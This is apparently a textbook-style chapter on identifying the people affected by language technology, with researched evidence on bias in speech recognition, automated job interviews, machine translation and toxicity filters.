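A team's first list of the people affected tends to favour users, because designers are used to imagining them. The University of Washington's *Societal Impact of NLP* contrasts two kinds of story about a product. A design scenario follows a user, typically to a happy outcome. A value scenario describes what has happened to users and everybody else after the product has been in wide use for years.

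One way to find the others is to trace the words that pass through the system. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020), a method for NLP researchers, lists five groups to look for: the researchers themselves, the producers of the data, the institutions that provide access to it, the people represented in it, and those who use it. This list is a good check on Bender's because it separates the people who produce data from those who appear in it. Callers to a benefits office talk about landlords, employers, sick relatives and former partners, who therefore appear in the recordings but not in the table above. The list also includes the other cities' benefits offices, which gave the supplier the calls and may have made promises to callers about how they would use them.

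Researchers using the method then record which groups are dominant in the setting and which are not. For the phone line, they would note that the office can stop a caller's income and that callers have little power over it. A caller who fears losing money may not complain about the line, so a low number of complaints would be poor evidence that the line works.

Tracing the words finds people connected to the data, but it can miss people who are harmed when the tool works as intended. Bender suggests asking who might be harmed, and how, if the technology works as intended, and who might be harmed if it doesn't.

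She illustrates them with GermEval 2020, a competition for German language technology. One task was to rank college applicants by intellectual ability from their writing alone. The organisers had combined each applicant's school grades and IQ scores into a ranking, and entrants had to build a program that reproduced it. Jacob Eisenstein, an NLP researcher, objected on a mailing list that American evidence shows racial bias in IQ tests, and that a program trained on biased scores could amplify the bias. Even if the scores were fair, he added, the program could introduce bias of its own by linking intelligence with the way particular racial groups write.

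Eisenstein's objection mostly concerns a program that misjudges people, but an accurate one could also do harm. If a program could estimate IQ from a page of prose, an employer could run it on an applicant's old blog posts without asking. The people at risk would include anyone who has published under their own name, whatever their race.

When the benefits line fails, the people affected are the callers whom the software misunderstands. If it handles most calls successfully, the city has a reason to employ fewer people. That affects the staff and also callers with complicated problems, who may find that fewer experienced staff remain to help them.

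Ziems and colleagues propose asking who has little say in design decisions, who is most likely to suffer harm now or later, and who might benefit in ways nobody intended. The last group is easy to forget, but it could include a firm that charges people to deal with the benefits office for them, which would profit from a phone line that is hard to use. If such firms start to advertise in the city, that is an early sign that callers are struggling.

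It also helps to split any group whose members differ in how much choice they have or in how they may be harmed. "Staff" in the table could mean the people who answer transferred calls, the managers who read statistics from the line, or the interpreters the office books for some appointments. A split is worthwhile when it changes an entry, but splitting callers by age, district, disability and language all at once would produce dozens of rows, most with the same entry in the last column.

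Finally, the team can show the list to people who know the setting and ask who is missing. A welfare adviser or a school secretary may know about the twelve-year-old callers. *Participatory Research as a Path to Community-Informed, Gender-Fair Machine Translation* recommends working through facilitators who have the community's trust and their own contacts in it, especially on sensitive topics. Debt is such a topic, since few people will discuss theirs with a software supplier they don't know.

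### When to stop

These methods all add people to the list, but none provides a way to tell when it is long enough. A missed payment, for example, affects the caller's landlord, the landlord's bank and eventually the bank's other customers. Ziems and colleagues admit that listing every indirect stakeholder can seem intractable, and that there is no formula for choosing which ones to prioritise. They advise designers to identify the most consequential groups early and involve them throughout.

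A workable rule is to add a group only if it would change what the team builds, tests or decides. The landlord's bank fails this test because it loses money only if the caller does, its loss is small, and anything that gets the payment to the caller also protects the bank. The callers' children belong on the list, even though they too are safe if the payment arrives, because they change how serious a delay is. An office might accept two weeks to correct a mistake if it thinks only of adult claimants, but set up an emergency payment if it considers that there may be a baby in the household.

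The rule depends on judgement, so a team in a hurry could use it to dismiss anyone inconvenient. To reduce this risk, the team can record which groups it left out and why, a step already called for in value sensitive design, so that others can dispute particular decisions. It can also keep adding people until reviewers from different backgrounds, such as a caller, a member of staff and a welfare adviser, have each checked the list and suggested nobody else who passes the test. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that the list is complete if they all come from the design team.

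Listing a group takes one line in a table, whereas interviewing its members or testing the tool with them can take weeks. A team with little money should therefore list many groups and choose a few to study. It should also update the list when the tool changes. If the benefits office later uses the recordings to look for fraud, the former partners and employers mentioned in them could be investigated, and the team would need to list them as separate groups.

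### How often researchers skip the step

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) provide some evidence on how often researchers say whom a biased language tool harms. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, they surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in NLP, which they found by searching the field's main archive for papers available before May 2020 and by following citations. They excluded work on speech. They sorted each paper by the harm it cited as motivation and the harm its methods measured or reduced.

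They found that 16% of the papers gave only a vague motive or none, and that 32% showed no apparent ethical concern, often treating bias as a matter of system performance. Thirty papers (21%) mentioned allocational harms such as losing a job, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Even papers with a clear motive often didn't explain who would suffer. One warned that word embeddings in translation systems or hiring aids could perpetuate "problematic biases in important societal contexts", without saying what the biases would do or to whom.

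Blodgett and colleagues show why it matters to list the people affected, using the phrase "racial bias" as an example. Some papers used it for embeddings that place African American names closer to unpleasant words, which is a problem for people whom others write about. Others used it for toxicity detectors that rate tweets as more offensive when they contain features of African American English, which is a problem for the people writing. A developer who fixes one problem may leave the other untouched and still accurately report having reduced racial bias.

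Their survey found that many papers failed to name the people affected, but it gives no figure. Surveys and frameworks did better, often naming those affected and recognising that groups can experience the same system differently. Their survey recommended that every paper on bias state why a system's behaviour is harmful, in what ways and to whom.

The survey is now more than six years old and predates today's chatbots. In *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, Bhandari (2025) surveyed a much smaller set of recent papers, checking specifically whether they named stakeholders. The 20 papers, all from 2025, were about cultural bias, such as models favouring Western customs when answering questions about Arab countries. Twelve (60%) named direct stakeholders vaguely or not at all, and only two (10%) clearly identified indirect ones. The standard was not demanding,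 since a stated hope of helping "Arabic-speaking communities" counted as naming stakeholders, although a promise of "more inclusive language technologies" did not.

These percentages are weak evidence. Even if the 20 papers had been a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 36% to 81% for the first figure and from about 1% to 32% for the second. But Bhandari picked papers for their relevance until there were enough to analyse. One person did all the coding, for a university course, and the paper still contains the placeholder "prior work in X, Y, and Z". It also reports that 95% of the 20 papers defined indirect stakeholders implicitly. Since 95% and 10% add up to more than 100%, at least one paper must have been counted as both clear and implicit, so it is unclear how the two categories were separated.

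The two surveys suggest that a team relying on published research about bias to identify who is at risk will often find that information missing, particularly for people who never use the tool. The surveys can't show whether practice has improved, because they covered different topics and used different questions. They also don't show what happens inside companies and public agencies, which may keep stakeholder lists that they never publish.

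### Is being affected the right test?

So far the list has included anyone who uses a tool or feels its effects, which is the definition that value sensitive design uses. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, argue that this definition is both too wide and too narrow. They imagine a system T that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and that judges consult in sentencing. For any person P, they take value sensitive design to hold that:

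1. P is a stakeholder if and only if P interacts with T or T affects P.
2. Designers should value P's perspective if and only if P is a stakeholder.

Under this definition of a stakeholder, designers of a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending should value the perspective of a judge who uses it, as one would expect. But the definition also covers the owner of a for-profit prison, because the tool affects the owner's income. If it overestimates the risk, courts may send more people to prison and the owner earns more. Ajmani and colleagues regard it as absurd that designers should value the owner's perspective, given the harm that the pursuit of profit has done in prisons, and conclude that the definition is too wide.

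To show that it is also too narrow, they let P be a legislator who never uses T and is unlikely to be affected by it in any meaningful way. The two premises imply that designers need not consult her, even about a system with large consequences for public policy. They consider the reply that T affects her voters, and so her chances of re-election, but answer that this wouldn't apply to a legislator with a seat for life. And if she counts because she might one day be a defendant, then so does everyone, and a corrupt legislator counts for more than an honest one because she is more likely to become a defendant.

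To rule out such replies altogether, they imagine a "divine alien legislator", a being the people of Earth have elected to make policy for them. It lives light-years away, nothing on Earth can affect it, and it doesn't care what happens here. Many people would say that designers should still listen to it because it holds a legitimate office, but the definition doesn't account for legitimacy.

They offer three replacements or additions, drawing on management research and critical race theory:

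- Legitimacy: P is a stakeholder if the system has a moral or contractual obligation to P. The prison owner drops out, since nobody owes him anything beyond what they owe everyone.
- Power, legitimacy and urgency: a stakeholder has at least one of these, and those with more of them rank higher. A researcher with a paper deadline has urgency alone and should not take priority.
- Marginalisation: the original definition stays, but designers give priority to people from systematically marginalised groups. A person from a racial minority with a previous conviction then takes precedence over the prison owner.

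The prison example depends heavily on the second premise. To "value" a perspective could mean finding out what it is or giving it weight in the design. It isn't absurd to find out what the prison owner wants. A team building a risk score should know that some companies profit from high scores, because those companies may lobby for a lower detention threshold. It would be absurd to weigh the owner's profits against a defendant's liberty, but listing him among the people affected doesn't require that.

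Ajmani and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that value sensitive design leaves designers to choose the "key" stakeholders, but object that it gives them no standard for choosing. This objection seems right. The definition helps a team notice who is affected, but it doesn't help much when those people want different things.

The legislator is less of a problem. Designers can consult an elected official because she has authority over the system, even if it does not affect her. The second premise rules this out only because it says "only if", and a team making a list has no reason to adopt that restriction. It can record who has the right to approve, change or stop the tool alongside the people the tool affects.

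The proposed alternatives also have problems. A test of contractual obligation would include the prison owner again if his company had paid for the system, and a test of power would include him if he had enough political influence. The argument that the alien legislator passes the legitimacy test is also incomplete. Voters elected the legislator, but that doesn't show that the system owes it anything, because the obligation might be to the voters.

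A greater worry is that legitimacy is hard to judge before the list exists. The people whose old calls trained the benefits line have no contract with the supplier. The supplier may still have a moral obligation to them, depending on what it did with the recordings and what they were told, but nobody will investigate that if the team has already left them out. Legitimacy is more useful for weighing claims once everyone is on the list.

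The benefits line has counterparts to both the prison owner and the legislator. If the city pays the supplier a fee for every call that ends without involving a member of staff, the supplier gains when callers give up, as the prison owner gains from high scores. The team should list the supplier and this interest, but not treat its wish for shorter calls as equal to a caller's need for a payment. The legislator's counterpart is the councillor whose committee can cancel the contract. She may never ring the line, but the team needs to know what evidence she would want before letting the contract continue.

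Giving priority to marginalised groups would settle a conflict between the supplier and the callers. It would help less if the office could afford to improve the line for dialect speakers or people who stammer, but not both. Both groups have a strong claim, so the team would need to find out how often the line fails each of them and what happens to them when it does.

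## Checking for harm to users, with and without a choice

A benefits office can test its phone line with dialect speakers and people who stammer to measure how often it gets their words wrong. How much each mistake harms them depends largely on whether they can do without the line. Phone dictation and automated job interviews may both use speech-to-text software. Someone dictating can type instead, but a job applicant often has to take the interview or give up the job, and may never learn that the software got her words wrong.

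### Word error rate

The word error rate (WER) compares a recogniser's transcript with a person's transcript of the same recording. For S substitutions, D deletions and I insertions, and N words in the person's transcript:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a caller says "she be working late on Tuesdays" and the recogniser produces "she working late on two days". It has deleted "be", substituted "two" for "Tuesdays" and inserted "days". Three mistakes in six spoken words is an error rate of 0.50. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 1.

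The measure gives every word equal weight. A transcript that drops the "not" from "I have not been paid" has an error rate of only 0.20, although it reverses the meaning. A team testing a benefits line should therefore also count errors in names, dates, amounts and negatives.

### The 2020 measurements

The rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers come from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020). The researchers ran recorded interviews through commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The 73 Black speakers lived in Princeville, North Carolina; Rochester, New York; and Washington, DC. The 42 white speakers lived in Sacramento and Humboldt County, California. The researchers cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and matched 2,141 snippets from each group by the speaker's age and gender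 and the snippet's length.

All five systems made more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. Microsoft's had the lowest error rates, 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers, and Apple's had the highest, 0.45 and 0.23. Black men had the highest average error rate, at 0.41, compared with 0.30 for Black women, 0.21 for white men and 0.17 for white women. These averages understate the difference for anyone who needs a usable transcript. If a transcript is useless once its error rate passes 0.5, that was true of 23% of the Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

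Koenecke and her co-authors also looked for the cause. Recognisers of that period combined an acoustic model, which links sounds to words, with a language model, which estimates what word is likely to come next. The systems' vocabularies included 98 to 99% of the words each group used, so vocabulary was not the problem. The Black speakers' word sequences were also slightly easier, on average, for three public language models to predict. But when the researchers compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words, the error rates for Black speakers were still about twice as high. They concluded that the systems handled Black speakers' pronunciation and rhythm poorly, probably because developers had trained them on too few recordings of Black speakers.

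The two groups came from different regions, so regional accents might explain some of the gap. The Princeville interviews were also recorded on cassette in 2004, which may have raised the error rate there. But the systems made more mistakes on snippets with more features of African American English. In Rochester, where speakers used the fewest of these features, the median error rate was 0.20, close to Sacramento's 0.18.

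Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, compared speakers from a single region, the Pacific Northwest. In 2022 they tested four commercial systems on word lists read aloud by 16 people, four from each of four ethnic groups. The average error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for Black speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Chicano speakers. Error rates thus differed by ethnic group even among speakers from one region, but the test was small, and IBM's system had the same rate for Black and white speakers.

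### Whether the gap has narrowed

Recognisers have changed a great deal since 2020, and many now pass the audio to a large language model. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine openly available models, including five of this newer kind. For ethnicity they used about 26,500 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences, so that vocabulary could not affect the comparison. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with all nine models. Two of the models show why it is hard to say whether the gap has narrowed:

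| Test | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five commercial systems, interviews (2020) | 35% | 19% | 16 points | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, read sentences (2026) | 8.45% | 2.79% | 5.66 points | 3.0 |
| Whisper-large-v3, read sentences (2026) | 10.25% | 9.42% | 0.83 points | 1.1 |

With Qwen's model, the difference in percentage points is about a third of the 2020 figure, but the ratio is larger. Neither comparison with 2020 is fair, because people speak more clearly when they read aloud than in an interview. Comparing the two newer models is more useful. Whisper's error rates for the two groups are almost equal, but Qwen's model makes fewer mistakes for both, so a team that chose by ratio alone would pick Whisper, the worse model for Black speakers. Ginjala and her co-authors recommend reporting each group's error rate as well as the ratio.

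They also found that a larger model can do worse. On Indian-accented speech, Whisper-large-v3 had an error rate of 19.0%, against 13.2% for the smaller Whisper-medium. Half of the larger model's mistakes were words that nobody had said. It transcribed one sentence about an unpopular officer as "the 1st day of the" over and over.

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems from 2021 to 2025 on other accents, using eight sets of recordings. Most of the speakers had learned English as a second language, and one set covered accents of the British Isles. In each set, the researchers compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap in error rate ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap shrank reliably over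 time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it started to grow again with the latest systems.

Comparing the standard accent with the worst-served one makes the gap look larger than it is for most accents. And with only 16 systems, the researchers could have missed a modest decline. But buyers still have reason for caution, because the error rate for one accent rose by 65 percentage points between one system and a later one from another developer. The error rate for Standard American English rose much less with such changes, perhaps partly because only 12 of the 61 tests the developers had reported took accents into account.

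Speech recognition has improved, but these measurements do not show that the gap has closed. Age matters too. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites research in which Whisper models of different sizes all did worse on children's speech. This is a problem for a benefits line that twelve-year-olds may ring on behalf of their parents.

### What failure does to users

In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) asked 215 Americans what they do when voice technology misunderstands them. The participants spoke under-represented varieties of English and came from Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson. Most (83%) repeated themselves. In Atlanta 58% changed the way they spoke, and at the other three sites 71% slowed down and 73% spoke louder. One Gulf Coast participant said, "I put on my white voice when I use it."

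Many participants blamed themselves even though they knew the developers were at fault. A Tucson participant described always wondering what they were doing wrong. An Atlanta participant said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Self-blame is a harm in itself, and it can also hide a fault from the developer, because people who blame themselves have little reason to complain. Gulf Coast participants expressed the most self-blame and were the least likely to report that they stopped using the technology.

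Across the four sites, about half of the participants (49.8%) said that they stopped using the technology when it failed. Some probably meant that they gave up on one attempt or one product, since everyone in the survey reported using voice technology regularly. The sample didn't include people who had abandoned it altogether. It also had no comparison group of mainstream English speakers, who sometimes have to repeat themselves too, so the survey is better evidence of what the participants experience than of how much more often they experience it.

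### An interview an applicant could not easily refuse

Many employers now use recorded interviews, in which applicants answer questions on a website with no interviewer present. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes these as replacing face-to-face interviews, so an applicant who refuses one may soon be asked to do another.

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Public Justice and other groups filed a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC over such an interview (Public Justice, 2025). They accused the tax software company Intuit and HireVue, which supplies the interview platform, of disability and race discrimination. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) gives the applicant's account. D.K. is a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks with a deaf accent. She had worked for Intuit for five tax seasons, received a bonus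 every year and helped to lead a team of about 400 tax advisers. In 2023 she warned the head of the company's accessibility team that HireVue might exclude disabled applicants. In 2024 she applied for promotion to seasonal manager, and Intuit required her to take a HireVue interview.

D.K. asked for a person to caption the spoken questions. According to the complaint, Intuit told her instead that the platform had subtitles, but she found no way to turn them on. She had to rely on her web browser's automatic captions, which made mistakes with complicated words. Intuit rejected her, and she later received feedback advising her to "practice active listening".

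The complaint alleges a second problem, with how HireVue's software processed her answers. The software can transcribe what applicants say, interpret the transcript and score it, so transcription errors could affect both the interpretation and the score. But the complaint includes no transcript or score from D.K.'s interview. It relies on research into similar software, including a study in which speech recognisers got half the words wrong, on average, for deaf and hard of hearing speakers. D.K. believed that the feedback came from HireVue's automated analysis because of the sender's address and the feedback's generic wording.

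Both companies have denied the allegations. A complaint is not a finding of discrimination, and the law requires the EEOC to keep charges confidential, so the outcome may not become public unless one of the parties announces it or goes to court. The allegation about captions does not depend on how anyone scored the answers, because even if a recruiter had watched the whole video, D.K. would have been answering questions she could not follow reliably.

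An earlier episode in the complaint shows how a team can discover this kind of error. Intuit used software to measure how closely employees followed a script on customer calls, and D.K. scored badly. Her high customer ratings made the score look odd, and she and her manager worked out that the software was misrecognizing her speech. Intuit then moved her from calls to text chat. An employer has no such ratings to compare with an outside applicant's bad score.

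### Language models as judges of interviews

An accurately transcribed interview can still be scored unfairly. For *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) collected practice interviews from 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland. They removed names and places from the transcripts and had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, rate each one from 1 to 5 on qualities such as hireability and storytelling. The Indian transcripts received lower scores on every quality. Sentence length and variety of vocabulary affected the scores, but the gap remained after the researchers accounted for such features.

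They then changed the names in the Indian transcripts to suggest a different gender, caste or region, and found no significant effect. Swapping names is a common test for discrimination, but someone auditing an interview tool this way would have passed these two models even though they gave Indian applicants lower scores.

The gap does not prove bias, because the two groups differed in more than nationality. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 from one university, whereas half of the UK group were 30 or older, and older people may have had more experience to describe. The researchers also used a Whisper model to transcribe the interviews. If it made more mistakes with Indian accents, as Whisper models did in Ginjala and colleagues' tests, some of the difference in scores may come from the transcripts. Correcting a sample of transcripts by hand and rescoring them would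 show how much. Both language models are now out of date, so an employer would need to repeat the test on its own system.

### When AI interviews help applicants

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, provide the best evidence in favour of automated interviews. Working with a recruitment firm, they randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The applicants were seeking entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). Human recruiters judged all the interviews and decided whom to hire, also taking account of a standardised test.

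*AI-led job interviews* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) quotes an abstract in which Jabarian and Henkel report that AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, contrary to professional recruiters' forecasts. Job starts also rose by 18% and 30-day retention by 17%, so the extra offers were probably not mistakes. Applicants rated AI and human interviews similarly overall.

Nearly four in five applicants who could choose their interviewer picked the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. AI interviews could be booked sooner, so some applicants may have picked the AI to get an earlier appointment. About 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems.

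These results are a good reason not to assume that an automated interview harms the people who have to take it. But the AI in this experiment only asked the questions, so the results are only weak evidence about software that also scores the answers. An average gain can also hide a loss for a small group. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, and the software can't follow the speech of 20 of them. Human interviewers make offers to 10% of each group, 100 people in all. If AI interviews lead to offers for 112 of the other 980 applicants and none of the 20, total offers still rise by 12%.

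### What choice changes

Being able to stop using a tool limits the harm it can do, provided that users can tell when it is failing and have a usable alternative. Someone dictating a message can see the mistakes on the screen, whereas a deaf viewer who relies on automatic captions can't hear what they leave out and, Bender warns, may not know what is missing. Dictation is a convenience for most people, but someone who can't type because of an injury may have no other way to write.

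When people stop using a program that fails them, those failures no longer appear in new usage data. Suppose 1,000 speakers of each of two language varieties try a dictation program that gets 5% of words wrong for the first group and 15% for the second. If everyone uses it equally, the average error rate is 10%. Three months later, 800 people from the first group and 400 from the second still use it, and the average has dropped to (800 × 5% + 400 × 15%) / 1,200, or about 8.3%. The developer sees an improvement although the program has not changed. Users who stay but change how they speak distort the figures further, because their recordings no longer contain the speech that the program got wrong.

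Developers can also mistake a system's failure for a user preference. Bhandari describes how television voice search works poorly with regional dialects in South-East Asia, so people type instead. A developer who looks only at how often people use each feature might conclude that they prefer typing.

When users can't leave, the failures they encounter stay in the data but may be misread. An employer that sees a low interview score will probably assume the applicant is weak and not hire her, so it never finds out how well she would have done the job. High usage doesn't show that the tool works either, since everyone who wants the job has to use it.

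The remedies also depend on whether users have a choice. For people who choose to use a speech recogniser, a better model can solve much of the problem. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes using software to pick out recordings of African American English and training a recogniser further on them. This reduced the gap in error rates by 38.9%, and users who were still dissatisfied could go back to typing.

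Applicants who can't refuse also need a way around the mistakes that remain. A human interviewer could have repeated a question for D.K. or asked her to clarify an answer. But human interviewers can be prejudiced against an accent too, and many applicants may prefer the AI interview, so it seems better to offer a person as an option than to abolish the AI interview.

A right to contest the result helps applicants who learn of a problem only afterwards. To use it, they need to see the transcript, and whoever reviews the decision needs to hear the recording, because a reviewer who reads only the faulty transcript is likely to repeat the mistake. The review also has to happen before the employer fills the job, or a successful challenge may bring only an apology.

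### What to check

If people use the tool by choice, the team should measure error rates for each language variety, using both ordinary conversation and reading aloud. It should also test with background noise, because a model that is equally accurate across accents in quiet conditions may not be in a noisy room. Ginjala and colleagues found that moderate noise raised the error rate of Qwen's model for Indian accents from 7.8% to 11.3%, while the rate for Canadian accents fell slightly. The team should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model. It should also contact people who have stopped using the tool and ask current users whether they change how they speak when using it.

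If people have to use the tool, the team needs to check each step from what they say to the decision. For an interview, this means having applicants with different accents and speech conditions take the whole interview, including the instructions, captions and time limits. People can then score the recorded answers without seeing the software's scores. Where the scores differ, the team can check whether the transcript, the software's scoring or the human judges were at fault. An employer that buys the tool should ask the supplier for results on people like its own applicants, and run its own test if the supplier has none.

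### Signs that a choice is nominal

An organisation may offer an alternative that few people can use in practice. In the complaint against Intuit, for example, D.K. knew how to ask for captions because she already worked there, but the interview invitation gave only an address for technical support. She was afraid to ask to skip the interview because Intuit had never offered that and she thought it would hurt her chances. An employer's records would show only that she took the interview.

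The team should have someone try to decline the tool, using only the information that an ordinary user receives. It should be suspicious if:

- people learn of the alternative only after the tool has failed them
- they have to disclose a disability, or justify themselves to someone who will also judge their application
- the alternative means a longer wait, an extra journey or a missed deadline
- a person conducts the interview, but the same software transcribes and scores it
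- almost nobody takes the alternative, even though many people have trouble with the tool.

The last sign may only mean that people prefer the tool. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, about a fifth of applicants chose a human interviewer even though AI interviews were quicker to book. If only one in a thousand of an employer's applicants chooses a human, the employer should ask some of the others whether they knew they could. It can also compare job offer rates between applicants who accept the tool and those who decline it. A lower rate among those who decline is a reason to look at individual decisions, though it does not prove that the employer penalises them, since the two groups may differ in other ways.

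## Checking for harm to people who never use the tool

Some people who don't use a language tool know that it exists, such as an applicant who turns down an automated interview. Many others affected by language technology don't know, because somebody else runs the software on their words or asks it about them. They don't appear in usage data or user testing. A team can find out how a tool could harm them by tracing the events that lead from its output to the harm and looking for points where a person or an institution could prevent it.

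A non-user in this sense may still use the product that contains the tool. Someone can post on Facebook every day and never use its translation feature, even though other people use it to read those posts.

### A mistranslated greeting

In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer at a building site in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. His caption said "good morning" in Arabic. *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (Language Log, 2017) quotes a report in the newspaper Haaretz that Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement. *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reports that they realised their mistake only while interrogating him, and then let him go.

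Haaretz also reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police confirmed the mistaken arrest but would neither confirm nor deny the newspaper's details, according to The Express Tribune's *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017).

Nobody outside Facebook seems to have established why the translation failed. Arabic speakers commenting on Language Log recognised the caption as a shortened colloquial greeting, literally "may He make them spend the morning". One guessed that the software had treated a letter as a typing error and read the word as "slaughter them". Another found an obscure dictionary sense of the verb, "to attack in the morning". A third pointed out that the phrase is more common in speech than in formal Arabic, so the software may have seen few examples of it. If that is right, more colloquial text in the training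 data would have helped. A Facebook engineering manager apologised to the man and his family in a statement to Gizmodo. He said the company had taken steps to deal with the problem, but that such mistakes might still happen from time to time.

Facebook expected its software to make more mistakes, so anyone relying on it needed to expect them too. A friend who saw "hurt them" under a picture of a smiling man with a coffee would probably have been puzzled and asked him about it. The police saw the same words and the bulldozer, a type of vehicle that attackers had used before, and concluded that he was planning an attack. Facebook's translation error led to an arrest because the police didn't check it with an Arabic speaker, who could have corrected it in seconds.

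A more accurate translator would still need the check, particularly if a police force screens posts in bulk. Suppose software translates a million posts, including ten real threats, and gets those ten right. If it also turns one in 10,000 harmless posts into a threat, it produces about 100 false alarms, and only 10 of the roughly 110 people flagged have made a threat. If such errors were ten times rarer, there would still be about ten false alarms, so about half of the people flagged would be innocent.

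Facebook did let readers rate translations, and a commenter on Language Log noticed the link for doing so in the screenshot of the post. But people who need a translation usually can't tell that it is wrong, and the post's author, who could have spotted the error at once, had no reason to look at his own post in Hebrew. A platform could show authors how their posts read in other languages, or warn readers when the software has low confidence in its translation of a sentence that sounds like a threat.

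These remedies only address harm caused by errors. Bender lists the arrest alongside another harm to an individual, in which someone searches for critics of the government and finds a person's blog post. The search engine worked as intended there, and a more accurate one would find more critics.

### Filters that flag a dialect

A filter that removes abusive posts also screens posts by people who never chose to use it. The process usually starts with annotators, whose labels train the filter, and ends with the platform, which decides what to do with flagged posts.

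Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found a problem at the first step. They examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000, and used a statistical model to estimate from each tweet's words whether it was in African American English. The more likely this was, the more often annotators had called the tweet offensive (a correlation of 0.42) or, in the larger collection, abusive (0.35). The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets it had not seen:

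| Result | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: inoffensive tweets flagged as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger collection: non-abusive tweets flagged as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Smaller collection: overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |

The last row shows how a routine check could miss the problem. A team that compared only accuracy would have concluded that the first classifier worked better for African American English. It scored well because annotators had labelled nearly all of those tweets offensive, so "offensive" usually matched their labels. The classifier got 5.7% of the tweets wrong and wrongly flagged 46.3% of those labelled inoffensive, so at most 0.057 / 0.463, or about 12%, had that label. The people who assembled the collection had searched Twitter for terms from a hate speech database, so the tweets were not a representative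 sample of how anyone writes.

The same classifier also showed bias on more ordinary tweets. When Sap and colleagues ran it on 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, it was 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African American authors offensive. This counts as bias only if the two groups' tweets are equally toxic on average, an assumption the researchers state.

They also tested whether information about dialect or race would change annotators' labels. They paid crowd workers to rate 1,351 tweets in three versions of the task, collecting five ratings per tweet in each version. One version showed only the tweet, another also gave its likely dialect, and the third asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, workers answered "yes" 42.5% of the time when they saw the tweet alone, 33.1%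 when they knew the dialect and 30.1% when they considered race. Considering race also made workers less likely to say that a tweet offended them personally, but knowing the dialect had no statistically significant effect on that answer.

So the labels depended partly on how the researchers set up the task, which a developer can change. But three-quarters of the workers who stated their race were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The researchers also did not train a new classifier on the labels to see whether it would flag fewer harmless posts.

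It also matters who labels the data. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found that annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A filter trained on their labels would remove more harmless posts by Black users and leave up more of the abuse aimed at them.

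Developers can also change how they train a classifier. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect toxic language while discouraging it from relying on signs of African American English. This substantially reduced false flags on the dialect and hardly affected hate speech detection.

### What newer filters do

Studies from 2025 still find the problem seen in the classifiers of 2019. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used open model, and found that its toxicity scores were on average 1.8 times as high for African American English as for Standard American English. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The services often relied on words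 such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many posts that argued against hatred or reclaimed a slur, and missed hate speech that contained no obvious slurs.

Many platforms are moving to language models that read a written policy and apply it to each post. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight such systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five annotators from the community concerned had judged whether each post used the slur as an insult or in a reclaimed sense, such as a sign of friendship. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the systems' agreement with the annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, where nearly every system scored below zero. WildGuard, which its makers designed to screen requests to chatbots rather than social media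 posts, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs.

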